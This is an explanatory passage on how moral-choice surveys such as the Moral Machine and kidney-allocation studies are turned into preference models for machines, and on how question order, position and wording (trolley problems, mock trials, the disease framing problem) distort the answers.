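# Order, framing and consistency effects in surveys used to teach machines public moral judgement

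## How does a survey of moral choices become a model of public judgement?

Preference elicitation means asking people what they would choose and building a statistical model from their answers. Businesses have used it since the 1970s to predict which products customers will buy. From about 2016, computer scientists and psychologists applied it to moral questions that a machine might have to settle, such as whom a self-driving car should spare when it cannot spare everyone, or which of two patients should receive a donor kidney. Developers of language models use a similar technique when they train a model on people's ratings of its replies.

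Answers in these surveys are stated preferences, which people report in reply to hypothetical questions rather than reveal through real choices. A preference model is any model trained on such choices or ratings to predict what people would choose. Its only information about morality comes from the answers, so a quirk of the questionnaire that changes the answers can change the model too.

Researchers write scenarios whose attributes vary, show people two at a time and ask them to choose one, fit a model to the choices, and then use the model to make decisions or to advise the people who make them.

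### Writing the scenarios

The best-known example is the Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes its design. In every dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes had failed. One group of characters would die if the car stayed on course and another if it swerved, and visitors clicked on the outcome they thought the car should bring about. The software drew each group, usually of one to five characters, from a cast of twenty that included a boy, an elderly woman, a homeless person, a female doctor and a dog.

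A session consisted of 13 dilemmas, which varied along nine dimensions. Twelve dilemmas tested six of these dimensions (species, age, gender, fitness, social status and the number of characters), with two dilemmas for each, and the thirteenth was entirely random. The other three dimensions varied across all the dilemmas: whether the car had to swerve to spare a group, whether the group was inside the car or on the road, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

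The supplement by Awad and colleagues describes how the software built each type of dilemma. For an age dilemma, it picked a number from one to five and drew that many matched pairs, such as a boy and a man, or a woman and an elderly woman. The younger member of each pair went to one side and the older member to the other, so the two groups had the same size and mix of sexes. The software also switched the left and right positions at random. These rules allowed about 26 million different dilemmas, and a visitor almost never saw the same one twice.

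A survey of this kind is a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several attributes of the paired options so that researchers can estimate each attribute's effect separately.

Whoever writes the scenarios also decides which attributes respondents can consider. The Moral Machine's designers chose the attributes themselves, while Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, asked the public first. They asked 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to name attributes that a kidney allocation policy morally ought to take into account and others that it ought not to. Age drew 80 mentions in favour and 10 against, though the instructions had given age as an example, which probably inflated the count. Health-related behaviour drew 53 mentions in favour, general health 44, and the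 next candidate, dependants, 18. The researchers kept the top three attributes and gave each two values, which made eight patient profiles. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had taken one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission.

### Collecting the comparisons

Both projects used pairwise comparisons, which show two options and ask which is better or should be chosen, but their scales were very different. The Moral Machine gathered 39.61 million decisions from about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Those people had chosen to visit the site, and among those who filled in its demographic survey, most were male, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. When Awad and colleagues reweighted the American respondents to match census data, every effect kept its direction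 and rank except the small preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers. This suggests that the American results don't depend much on the sample's mix of age, sex, income and education, but reweighting cannot correct for other differences between the public and people who seek out a website about driverless cars.

Freedman and colleagues recruited 289 new workers and asked each of them to compare all 28 possible pairs of profiles, in random order, which gave 8,092 comparisons. Half the workers saw the two profiles in reversed positions on the screen. Each worker could judge every pair because there were few profiles. The Moral Machine covered nine dimensions, so it could record only a small part of each person's views.

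### Fitting a model

The simplest summary of a conjoint experiment is the average marginal component effect, or AMCE: the average change in the probability that an option is chosen when one of its attributes changes. To compute it, the researchers give each dilemma two rows of data, one per group, and mark each row 1 if the respondent spared the group and 0 if not. With complete randomisation, the AMCE for age is a difference between two shares:

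$$\text{AMCE} = \frac{\text{younger groups spared}}{\text{younger groups shown}} - \frac{\text{older groups spared}}{\text{older groups shown}}$$

Suppose that 1,000 dilemmas set a younger group against an older one, and respondents spare the younger group 745 times. The AMCE is then 0.745 − 0.255 = 0.49, the value that Awad and colleagues obtained for age. The strongest of the nine preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The weakest, for letting the car stay on course, was 0.06. The strengths varied between countries. For example, the preference for sparing the young was much weaker in a cluster of mostly Asian and Islamic countries than in Latin America.

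The Moral Machine was not fully randomised, however. Passengers cannot jaywalk, so the software never gave them a legal status. It never set passengers against other passengers, and it always paired a group that dies if the car stays on course with one that dies if it swerves. Dilemmas without traffic signals also appeared more often than dilemmas with them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ConjointNet*, say that conjoint analysis requires full randomisation and that the Moral Machine lacks it. Awad and colleagues rely on a weaker condition, that an attribute be random once certain others are held fixed. They compared passengers with pedestrians only where no traffic signals were present, and gave more weight to the rarer combinations. These steps correct the bias, but the AMCE still reflects the design of the questionnaire as well as the views of the public. The main analysis almost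 always set the young against the old, and never the young against the young. If half of the age dilemmas had paired groups of the same age, respondents could not have favoured the young in those dilemmas, and the AMCE would have fallen to about half of 0.49 even if nobody's views had changed.

An AMCE describes an average and was never meant to predict particular choices. For prediction, researchers need a score for every option. The Bradley–Terry model provides one by making the log-odds of choosing A over B equal to the difference between their scores:

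$$\ln\frac{P(A \text{ over } B)}{P(B \text{ over } A)} = s_A - s_B \quad\text{so that}\quad P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

In a kidney comparison with invented weights, being 30 adds 1.5 to a patient's score, drinking rarely adds 1.0, and having no other major illness adds 0.8. Patient A is 30, drank heavily and has had skin cancer, so A scores 1.5. Patient B is 70, drank rarely and is otherwise healthy, so B scores 1.0 + 0.8 = 1.8. A's score minus B's is −0.3, and the probability that a respondent gives the kidney to A is 1/(1 + e^0.3), or about 43%.

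Freedman and colleagues write the same model with positive strengths, p = e^s, which makes the probability of choosing A p_A/(p_A + p_B). The strengths they fitted to real answers for these two profiles were 0.036 and 0.070, giving A a 34% chance of being chosen. Because they pooled all their respondents, this is the probability that a randomly chosen participant picks A. It would be the same if 34% of participants always chose A or if every participant chose A 34% of the time.

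The usual justification for the formula is random utility, the assumption that a person gives each option a fixed value plus a random disturbance, drawn anew for each choice, and picks the option with the higher total. Disturbances that follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with one long tail, give the Bradley–Terry model, and normally distributed ones give the closely related Thurstone–Mosteller model.

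Adding up attribute weights is a simplification that reduces accuracy. Zhang and colleagues found that, on about 15 million Moral Machine dilemmas involving only pedestrians, a linear model predicted 71.9% of choices, while a neural network that could capture interactions between attributes predicted 78.9%.

### Using the model to decide

Two projects from the late 2010s went all the way from survey answers to a decision. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) took 18.25 million Moral Machine comparisons by 1.3 million people, whom they called voters, and fitted a separate Thurstone–Mosteller model to each voter's answers. They described every outcome x by 23 features, mostly counts of the different characters. Each voter's model was a list of 23 weights, β, and the value of an outcome was the weighted sum β·x. They then averaged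 all the voters' weights into a single list. A car facing a dilemma would use these averaged weights to score each option and choose the one with the highest score.

This averaging has a proven link to voting. If preferences follow the averaged model, the top-scoring option is also an acceptable winner under any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for rising in the voters' rankings. Most familiar rules meet these conditions, so the car can choose the top-scoring option without running a vote.

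Noothigattu and colleagues checked the averaged model by comparing its choices with the outcome of a simulated vote among the individual models. The two agreed in 98.2% of cases with two options and in 95.1% with ten. These figures measure how well the average matches the 1.3 million fitted models, not how well each fitted model matches its voter. Voters had supplied about 14 comparisons each on average, fewer than the number of weights to be estimated. In the team's simulations, with artificial voters and only ten features, the method reached the right group decision 84.3% of the time with 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4% with 100. The researchers acknowledged that visitors might be ill-informed or hasty, and expected much of the resulting noise to cancel out in the average, but that will happen only if the errors do not lean the same way. They also pointed to a sister project on distributing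 donated food in Pittsburgh, where a few dozen people involved in the scheme served as voters. Many of them answered as many as 100 comparisons each, and the models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

Freedman and colleagues used their scores in a kidney exchange, where patients who have a willing but incompatible donor trade donors with one another. An algorithm searches for the set of swaps that yields the most transplants, and several sets often tie. The researchers first ran the ordinary algorithm to find the maximum number of transplants. They then ran it again, requiring at least that number and maximising the total score of the patients who would receive a kidney. The scores could only break ties, because no one in the survey had been asked to weigh two patients against three.

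In 20 simulated runs of five years each, the ordinary algorithm and the new one both found a match for about 62% of the pairs. The ordinary algorithm did this regardless of profile, while the new one matched the most favoured patients (young, light-drinking and healthy) nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Almost all of the change was among pairs whose blood types made them hard to match.

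Noothigattu and colleagues objected that a choice probability does not measure social benefit. If people prefer a young patient to an old one 90% of the time, it does not follow that the young patient's life is worth nine times as much. The kidney results weaken this objection. When Freedman and colleagues replaced their scores with nearly equal numbers in the same order, running from 1 down to 0.993, the matches barely changed, so only the ranking of the profiles mattered. But a follow-up paper, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), raises the problem that an algorithm using a ranking will always prefer the top profile to a young, healthy heavy drinker. By the fitted scores, about nine choices in a hundred go the other way, and those choices have no influence on the outcome.

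### Where the work stands in 2025 and 2026

Both systems were demonstrations, and Freedman and colleagues advised against using their weights in a real exchange. The approach has since moved closer to practice, mostly in medicine. A meeting summary from OPTN (2022), the US Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, describes an exercise prepared for public comment that January. It asked participants to compare the goals of kidney allocation, such as medical urgency, in pairs, and the answers were to inform the committee's discussion of how much weight to give each goal. Larkin (2022), in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys*, reported the community's results in April. Using survey answers to advise a committee is much more modest than having a car act on a score.

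Researchers have also asked people to compare whole policies or their results instead of individual patients. Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, asked people to compare policies for giving COVID-19 patients scarce hospital beds, and let them say they were indifferent. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, argue that asking whether patient A should come before patient B confuses means with ends, since people care about how the whole system performs. Their participants compared two sets of results for the US heart transplant system on six measures, including years of life gained and survival on the waiting list, and could answer "too close to call". An algorithm chose each question based on earlier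 answers and needed about 40 questions per person.

The researchers then trained an allocation policy on the averaged weights. In simulation, it achieved 95% of the value possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the current US policy. Value here is defined by the elicited weights, so both percentages are only as reliable as the survey. The survey had 26 participants, all from academic communities. On ten new questions, each person's fitted model reproduced an average of 75.8% of that person's answers.

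In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) question the weighted sum itself, starting from evidence that people simplify their choices. Some people consider only whether a patient has any dependants, and some just count how many attributes favour each patient. The models learn how a person edits each attribute, then combine the results, for instance with the Bradley–Terry formula. For choices about who should receive a kidney, these models are at least as accurate as earlier ones, and they show which rule each person seems to follow.

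Kidney dilemmas are now also used to test language models. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) and *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) both give language models these dilemmas and compare their responses with human ones. Both papers also describe the human answers as unstable, which makes those answers harder to use as a standard.

### What the pipeline takes for granted

From the Moral Machine to the heart transplant study, the step from answers to public judgement needs four assumptions.

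The answers must not depend on how the dilemmas are presented. Awad and colleagues formally state part of this requirement as a condition for estimating any AMCE: a respondent would make the same choice wherever the dilemma appeared in the session and whichever option was on the left. Cousins and colleagues make the requirement about option order an axiom, so the probability of choosing A over B must be the same when B comes first. Wording and viewpoint must not affect the answers either, although neither condition mentions them.

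People must also give stable answers, meaning that someone who meets the same dilemma next week will resolve it the same way, apart from random slips. The Moral Machine's data provide little evidence of this, because its visitors almost never saw the same dilemma twice.

A survey's options have to cover what people want to say. The Moral Machine forced users to choose between two alternatives, so they could not treat them equally, abstain or express indecision. In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues concede that users could not say outright that age should be ignored, a limitation that critics have strongly emphasised.

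Finally, answers to hypothetical dilemmas must carry over to real cases. Awad and colleagues see no alternative to hypothetical questions if society is to settle the ethics of self-driving cars before they go on sale, since nobody can yet record the choices of actual buyers. But the dilemmas told respondents with certainty who everyone was and who would die, while a car on a real road would have to estimate both.

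## Does the order of the questions change the answers?

An order effect is a change in answers caused by the sequence or position of questions, options or attributes. Each visitor to the Moral Machine answered 13 dilemmas in a row, and each worker in the kidney survey by Freedman and colleagues compared 28 pairs of patients. In surveys like these, an earlier dilemma can influence the answer to a later one. Respondents can also click the option on the left more often than the one on the right, whatever it shows. Within a patient's profile, they can give more weight to the attribute in the top row than to the one in the bottom row.

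Researchers test for each of these by keeping the content fixed and varying the order at random. To test sequence, they have half the respondents judge case A first and the other half judge case B first, then compare the two groups' answers to each case. To test position, they swap left and right at random and count how often people choose the left option, which should be about half the time if position makes no difference. To test attribute order, they shuffle the rows and check whether an attribute such as age has more influence at the top of a profile than at the bottom. Moral psychologists have mostly studied sequence, usually with the trolley problem.

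### Push before Switch

In the Switch version of the trolley problem, a runaway boxcar is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the Push version, the only way to save the five is to push someone into the boxcar's path. Most people find it acceptable to divert the boxcar but not to push someone in front of it.

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave both versions to 324 professional philosophers, 753 academics from other fields and 1,389 people outside universities, and varied which version came first. Respondents rated each action on a seven-point scale from extremely morally good to extremely morally bad. Among people outside universities, 53% gave both actions the same rating when Switch came first, and 68% did when Push came first. The figures were 55% and 71% for academics in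 other fields, and 54% and 73% for philosophers. People who began with Push condemned it and then tended to condemn Switch as well, while those who began with Switch often approved of it and then condemned Push.

The study also included pairs about moral luck, such as a drunk driver who hits a tree and one who hits a girl. Other pairs contrasted doing harm with allowing it, such as snatching a drowning person's life vest and failing to offer one. Across all the pairs, order affected philosophers about as much as everyone else.

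A follow-up study had a better chance of detecting any effect of expertise. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated Switch and one other case, which was Push for half of them and Drop for the rest. In Drop, a lever opens a trapdoor and the victim falls into the boxcar's path. On a scale where 4 is neutral and higher numbers are worse, Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, so the average verdict moved from slightly good to slightly bad. The other cases moved less, and in the opposite direction. Push averaged 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 when it came second, and Drop averaged 4.8 and 4.3. Respondents gave Push and Switch the same rating 24% of the time when Switch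 came first and 45% when Push came first. For Drop and Switch, the shares were 46% when Switch came first and 70% when Drop came first.

### Expertise and time to think

The 2015 study found no kind of expertise that reduced the effect. About three-quarters of the philosophers already knew the trolley problem and the main principle philosophers use to explain it, and 40% said they had held a stable opinion on it before taking part. Neither group was less sensitive to order than other philosophers. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, the share who rated the two cases alike rose from 26% when Switch came first to 56% when it came second, compared with a rise from 42% to 52% among the other philosophers. That difference could be due to chance, but it gives no evidence that specialists are less affected by order.

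A forced delay did not reduce the order effect either. Half the participants had to wait 15 seconds after reading each case before they could answer, and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of the scenario. They spent a median of 98 seconds on the first case, twice as long as the control group. They also distinguished between the two cases more often, giving them the same rating 39% of the time, against 54% in the control group. But order shifted their answers just as much. A minute or two is still a short time to think about a hard moral question, so this is weak evidence about what a long discussion might do.

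In *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, Rini objects to the comparison in the 2012 study. A philosopher who has met these cases many times is not doing the same task as someone reading them for the first time, so similar results need not mean similar skill. Rini adds that the experiments may pick up fleeting reactions, while philosophers build theories from considered judgements that have proved stable. The 2015 finding about people with stable opinions partly answers this, though it relies on their own reports of stability. The dispute matters less for a survey of the public, because participants from outside universities also showed the effect, and a website that collects quick clicks is likely to get first reactions.

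The same study included a less emotional test. Participants read about a disease that was expected to kill 800 people. Programme A would save 200 for certain, and programme B had a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Some participants read how many people would be saved, and others read how many would die. Each participant also answered a similar problem about a nuclear meltdown, with the opposite wording. The wording had a large influence when a problem came first, with 79% of philosophers choosing the gamble in the version about deaths and 32% in the version about lives saved. When the same problems came second, choices in both versions were closer to an even split. Answering the first problem had apparently made participants more likely to answer the second the same way. Again, neither philosophical training nor the delay made a detectable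 difference.

### Do the cases change people's principles?

If order changes verdicts on particular cases, it may also change the general principles people endorse afterwards. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked about the Doctrine of the Double Effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than to cause the same harm as a foreseen side effect. The doctrine would explain why pushing is worse than switching.

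Schwitzgebel, in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), reports that 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine if they had seen Switch first, and 46% if they had seen Push first. When the order of the moral luck cases pushed in the same direction as the order of the trolley cases, the figures were 70% and 28%. Among ethicists with doctorates, they were 62% and 29%. Every participant had read every case before being asked about the doctrine, so the groups differed only in the order. Schwitzgebel concludes that order influenced some philosophers' verdicts, and that they then chose a principle to justify them.

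The result is less secure than these gaps suggest. Order did not affect whether the public or academics in other fields endorsed this doctrine. It did affect their views on a principle about acts and omissions, but it had no effect on philosophers' views of that principle. In 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman failed to reproduce the original finding: 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine when Switch came first and 62% when it came second. The new questionnaire put the disease and meltdown problems before the question about principles and left out the moral luck cases. Only 66 philosophers took part under conditions close to the original ones, too few to settle whether the first result was a fluke.

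Another comparison in the 2015 data did show that the cases people read influenced the principles they endorsed. Among non-philosophers, 60% endorsed the doctrine after reading Push but only 50% after reading Drop, although the doctrine condemns both actions because each uses the victim's death as a means. The likely explanation is that Push looked much worse than Switch because of the physical contact, and people then chose a principle that would separate the two. If a survey asks people for their principles after a series of dilemmas, agreement between the two sets of answers is therefore weak evidence that the principles produced the choices.

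### Why the effect runs mostly one way

Approving of Switch does little to make people approve of Push. *Order Effects in Moral Judgments* (Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel, 2011) reviews several experiments that show this pattern. In a 2008 study by Lanteri and colleagues, 94% of participants found switching acceptable when they judged it first and 78% when they judged it after pushing. The share who found pushing acceptable was 46% in one order and 48% in the other. Wiegmann and colleagues also reanalysed data from 1996, in which participants rated their agreement with switching on a scale from −5 to +5. Average agreement fell from 2.9 to 1.5 when participants first judged two medical dilemmas in which saving five patients meant killing a healthy person. Ratings of those two dilemmas were nearly the same in either order.

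They then ran their own experiment with 50 participants at the University of Göttingen. In the story, a railway employee could save three workers by an action that would kill one stranger. The story had five versions, which changed in small steps from Push to Switch. Half the participants started with Push and ended with Switch, and the other half did the reverse. Participants rated on a scale from 1 to 6 whether the employee should act.

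Switch averaged 4.08 when it came first, and 17 of 25 people agreed with the action. When it came last, it averaged 2.68, and 17 of 25 disagreed. Push averaged 2.16 in both orders. Disapproval carried over from case to case more often than approval did. Of the 20 people who started by rejecting Push, 17 still rejected the action when they reached Switch. Of the 17 who started by approving of Switch, 11 disapproved when they reached Push.

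A separate group of students, who each judged only one version, gave Switch an average of 4.45. People who saw Switch first gave it a similar average, 4.08, but those who saw Push first gave it only 2.68. Randomising the order, the usual remedy, would combine these into an average of 3.38, which indicates slight disapproval, although most people approve of switching when they consider it alone.

Many researchers think rejection carries over from Push to Switch because people wish to be consistent. The two cases involve the same numbers of deaths, so someone who has just condemned one may feel awkward about approving of the other. But the same wish should lead people who have approved of Switch to approve of Push, and it doesn't. Researchers therefore have to add that Push seems so plainly wrong that few people will change their verdict on it. Wiegmann and colleagues suggest a variation, in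 which people feel a need to justify a prohibition but seldom a permission. Someone who rejects Push may settle on a reason such as "you must not kill an innocent person", which applies equally to Switch, whereas someone who approves of Switch has formed no such reason to apply to Push.

Lanteri and colleagues favoured an explanation based on emotion. Brain-imaging studies have linked cases like Push to more activity in regions involved in emotion. On this view, a strong emotional reaction fixes people's verdict on Push and then affects their cooler reasoning about Switch, while that reasoning has little effect on the emotion. The Drop case is a problem for a version of this account that relies on physical contact. Drop involves no contact, and people judged it less harshly than Push, but it changed how often people treated the two cases alike by about as much as Push.

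A third kind of explanation is that the order affects which parts of a case's causal structure people notice. Pulling the switch has two effects, along separate paths: the boxcar misses the five, and it hits the one. People who see Switch first may concentrate on the rescue. In Push, the rescue happens through the victim's body, so nobody can think about it without thinking about the victim. After seeing Push, people may notice mainly what pulling the switch does to the one on the side track. Seeing Switch first has less effect on answers to Push because the victim in Push can't be overlooked. Sam Rickless suggested something similar in a comment on Schwitzgebel's post: people who see Switch first may notice that it diverts an existing threat, while people who see Push first may notice that Switch involves acting at all. If the first case draws attention to something that matters, the change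 in the second answer might be an improvement.

### Judges, jurors and a shipwreck

Experiments on legal decisions make all of these explanations harder to accept. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (Troop and Lagnado, 2025) reports five studies with 1,023 participants in total, nearly all without legal training. Three tested the effect of one case on another.

In the first, 199 people took the role of a judge deciding whether a hospital patient could lawfully end his life there so that his organs could save two others. The patient had multiple sclerosis in one version and long-term depression in the other. When the multiple sclerosis case came first, 61 of 98 people granted the request, compared with 39 of 101 when it followed the depression case. Most people refused the request in the depression case in either order, though the share refusing was slightly higher when it came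 second. This resembles the trolley results, where seeing a clearly unacceptable case first made people less likely to approve of a more acceptable one.

The second study had a different result. About 200 people acted as jurors in a murder trial after a shipwreck. In one case, a starving captain and mate secretly agreed to kill the apprentice in his sleep and eat him. In the other, the three men drew lots, the captain lost, and he let the others kill him. Participants rated how reasonable the defence of necessity was, from 0 to 100. They found it more reasonable when the crew had drawn lots, and their rating of that case did not change significantly with order. The rating of the apprentice case was 51.5 when it came first, but 36.2 when it came second. Judging the more acceptable case first therefore made the two verdicts less alike.

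The third study confirmed this with a further 300 people. Of those who judged only the apprentice case, 72 of 102 voted guilty, compared with 90 of the 98 who had first judged the drawing of lots. A wish for consistency can't easily explain why people's answers to the two cases moved further apart. The emotional account doesn't fit the result well either, because the secret killing of a sleeping man should be the case that provokes a fixed reaction, yet it was the one on which verdicts changed.

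A better explanation may be that the drawing of lots reminded people that the crew had a fairer way to choose. Troop and Lagnado tested this by giving jurors that information without the other case, and found little effect. When a prosecutor mentioned drawing lots, 75 out of 100 jurors gave guilty verdicts, barely more than in the group that judged the apprentice case alone. A vivid account of a real whaling crew who drew lots after their ship sank in 1820 raised guilty verdicts only from 63% to 68%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Discussion in groups of up to six, which might have brought up the idea, left the rate at 72%. These tests may have been too weak, since even after the whaling story only 37% of participants mentioned a fairer method when asked what the sailors could have done differently. Deciding a case may also have an effect that reading about it does not.

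*The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a review of experiments on moral intuition, compares the order effect to a ratchet, because an earlier case can make later judgements stricter but not more lenient. This description fits most of these results better than any of the explanations. Every significant shift in the legal studies was towards refusal or conviction. In the 2015 trolley study, however, people judged Push and Drop slightly less harshly after Switch than before it, a change that a smaller experiment could easily have missed.

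Many people seem not to notice the influence. In the second legal study, 61% said that the first case had not affected their decision on the second. Nearly a third of them had given different verdicts in the two cases, compared with 45% of those who thought they had been influenced.

The sizes of the shifts can be compared with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The value for Switch in the Göttingen experiment was calculated from the averages and standard deviations in the paper.

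| Experiment | Case that moved more | *d* | Case that moved less | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015 | Switch | 0.62 | Push | 0.18 |
| Wiegmann and colleagues | Switch | 0.95 | Push | 0.00 |
| Troop and Lagnado, organ donation | Multiple sclerosis | 0.43 | Depression | 0.18 |
| Troop and Lagnado, shipwreck | Apprentice killed | 0.51 | Lots drawn | 0.18 |

The largest value should be treated with some caution because it comes from the smallest experiment. The review of moral intuition found signs that journals had favoured studies with striking order effects, although its author still thought the effect was probably real. All these researchers also chose pairs of cases that favour opposite answers, and a survey about self-driving cars or kidney allocation contains fewer such contrasts. However, Wiegmann and colleagues think their effect was so strong because each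 case closely resembled the one before, though they did not test this by varying the similarity. Successive Moral Machine dilemmas also resemble each other very closely, so order may affect those answers too.

### Left or right, top or bottom, early or late

The trolley and legal experiments presented one case at a time, so they provide no figures on preference for the left or right option to compare with those in the table. The disease problem offered two options, but the safe programme was always A and the gamble always B, so anyone who chose an option because it came first would look cautious. That would not explain the difference between the two wordings, since both groups saw the options in the same order.

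A position effect only dilutes the result when software switches the sides at random, as the Moral Machine did. Young and old characters appear on the left equally often, so a habit of clicking on the left favours neither. If 5% of clicks had gone to the left regardless of what was there, an AMCE of 0.49 for age would have been about 0.52 without those clicks. A sequence effect is different, because judging Push first moves opinion about Switch in a particular direction. The kidney survey reversed the profiles for half its workers, so it can be checked for a position effect. If there is none, the share who choose the younger patient in each pair should be equal in both halves of the sample.

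The nearest evidence on attribute order comes from mock trials. Troop and Lagnado summarise experiments that changed the order of evidence within a single case. Most found that the evidence people heard last had more influence, a few found an advantage for what came first, and one pair of researchers found that evidence was more persuasive in story order than in random order. A juror hears evidence piece by piece and may forget the beginning, while a worker comparing kidney patients can see age, drinking and health all at once. An advantage for the last item is therefore less likely in a short profile, but people may still read the top row and skip the rest, especially when the profile is long.

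Fatigue is a separate worry for surveys that ask each person dozens of questions, as the kidney and heart transplant studies did. A tired respondent may answer at random or fall back on one simple rule, such as always choosing the younger patient. Faster answers alone are a poor sign of fatigue. In the control group of the 2015 trolley study, the median response time fell from 49 seconds for the first case to 34 for the second, but the second case repeated much of the first, so people had less to read.

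In the Göttingen experiment, Push received exactly the same average rating whether it came first or fifth, so there is no sign that five questions tired people, though a modest change could go unnoticed in a group of 25. Five questions are also far fewer than the 28 in the kidney survey. Each worker in that survey saw the pairs in a random order, so the early and late questions covered the same mix of patients. If workers grew careless, their later choices should follow the patients' attributes less closely than their earlier choices did. If they fell back on a simple rule, their later choices should be easier to predict, with one attribute counting for more and the others for less.

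## Do wording and viewpoint change the answers?

Even with the question order fixed, a designer has to decide how to describe each dilemma. A kidney survey can ask which patient should receive the organ or which should go without. A survey about self-driving cars can state how many people would live or how many would die. It can ask what the car should do or what the respondent would do, and it can tell respondents to imagine themselves inside the car or in front of it.

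A framing effect is a change in answers caused by describing the same situation differently. It can be hard to decide whether two descriptions are of the same situation. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) uses Druckman's 2004 distinction between equivalency and emphasis frames. Equivalency frames give the same facts in different words, such as a project with a 70% chance of success or a 30% chance of failure. Emphasis frames point to different considerations, such as government aid to the poor as a humanitarian act or as public spending. Decision theorists hold that a preference should not depend on which of two equivalent descriptions a person reads, a principle they call description invariance. This principle doesn't apply to emphasis frames, because someone who changes their mind about aid may be responding to a different reason.

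Changes to the question or the viewpoint don't fit neatly into either category. "Would you do it?" is a different question from "Is it right?", and telling people that they are the passenger gives them information about themselves but not about the accident.

### Two hundred saved or four hundred dead

The disease problem is by far the most studied equivalency frame. Tversky and Kahneman (1981) introduced it in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman later adapted it for philosophers. In the original, the disease was expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 students chose between programme A, which would save 200 people, and programme B, which had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and would otherwise save nobody. A second group of 155 chose between programme C, under which 400 people would die, and programme D, which had a one-in-three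 chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Programmes A and C are equivalent, as are B and D. Yet 72% chose the certain programme when the outcomes were described as lives saved, and 22% did when they were described as deaths.

Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and each further life adds less value than the one before. Suppose that value grows with the square root of the number of lives. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth √200, or about 14.1, and a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth √600 ÷ 3, or about 8.2, so people choose the certain programme. When the same outcomes are described as deaths, 400 certain deaths are worth −√400, or −20, and a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths is worth −⅔ × √600, or about −16.3, so people choose the gamble.

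The effect is easy to reproduce, though it is usually smaller than in the original study. *Online panels in social science research* found it among workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where Freedman and colleagues recruited respondents for their kidney study. When the wording was about lives saved, 73.7% of workers chose the programme with the certain outcome, compared with 41.0% when it was about deaths. The gap was 33 percentage points, down from 50 in the original.

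*Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* (Rachev, Han and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest replication, with answers from 88,181 people in 47 countries collected in the first months of the pandemic. The odds of choosing the certain programme were about three and a half times as high when the wording counted lives saved rather than lives lost. This is a standardised difference (*d*) of 0.69, a little above the 0.60 from an earlier replication in 36 samples. The effect varied between countries and was weaker among people who said they knew the problem. The effect is clearly real, but the exact figure may not hold for the general public, because the respondents came through social media and nearly three-quarters were women.

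It is less clear how far the framing effect extends to other moral questions. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants in total. In experiments that gave each wording to a different group, the average *d* was 0.50. It was 0.55 for the original disease problem and 0.46 for everything else, which included many close variants of that problem. Small studies with weak effects were suspiciously rare, and when the researchers estimated what the missing ones would have shown, the average fell to 0.22. That correction probably goes too far, because the original disease problem supplied nearly half of the results and 0.22 is hard to reconcile with the 0.60 and 0.69 from the large replications. For less familiar scenarios, though, the true effect could well be small.

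None of these averages gives the share of people whom the wording influences. McDonald and colleagues criticise an earlier review for treating the gap between two groups as that share. If Tversky and Kahneman's two groups were alike, at least 50% of the students would have switched programmes with the wording. The share could be as high as 94%, because some people may have switched in the opposite direction.

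### Did both groups read the same facts?

Critics have long argued that the two versions are not equivalent for an ordinary reader. "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400, so a reader may take it to mean that at least 200 will be saved. A reader may likewise take "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will die. On those readings, the certain programme is better in the first version than in the second, so people who change their choice are not making a mistake.

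In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) gave 1,697 American adults four problems, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. With the usual wording, 23.8% chose the gamble when the problem was about gains and 47.5% when it was about losses. Other participants read complete descriptions, which gave both the good and the bad part of each outcome, such as how many people would be saved and how many would not. For them, the figures were 25.0% and 34.9%. Complete descriptions therefore reduced the gap by more than half, to about ten points. Earlier studies had generally found no gap with complete descriptions, but most of them had fewer than 100 participants in that condition, and DeKay had 477.

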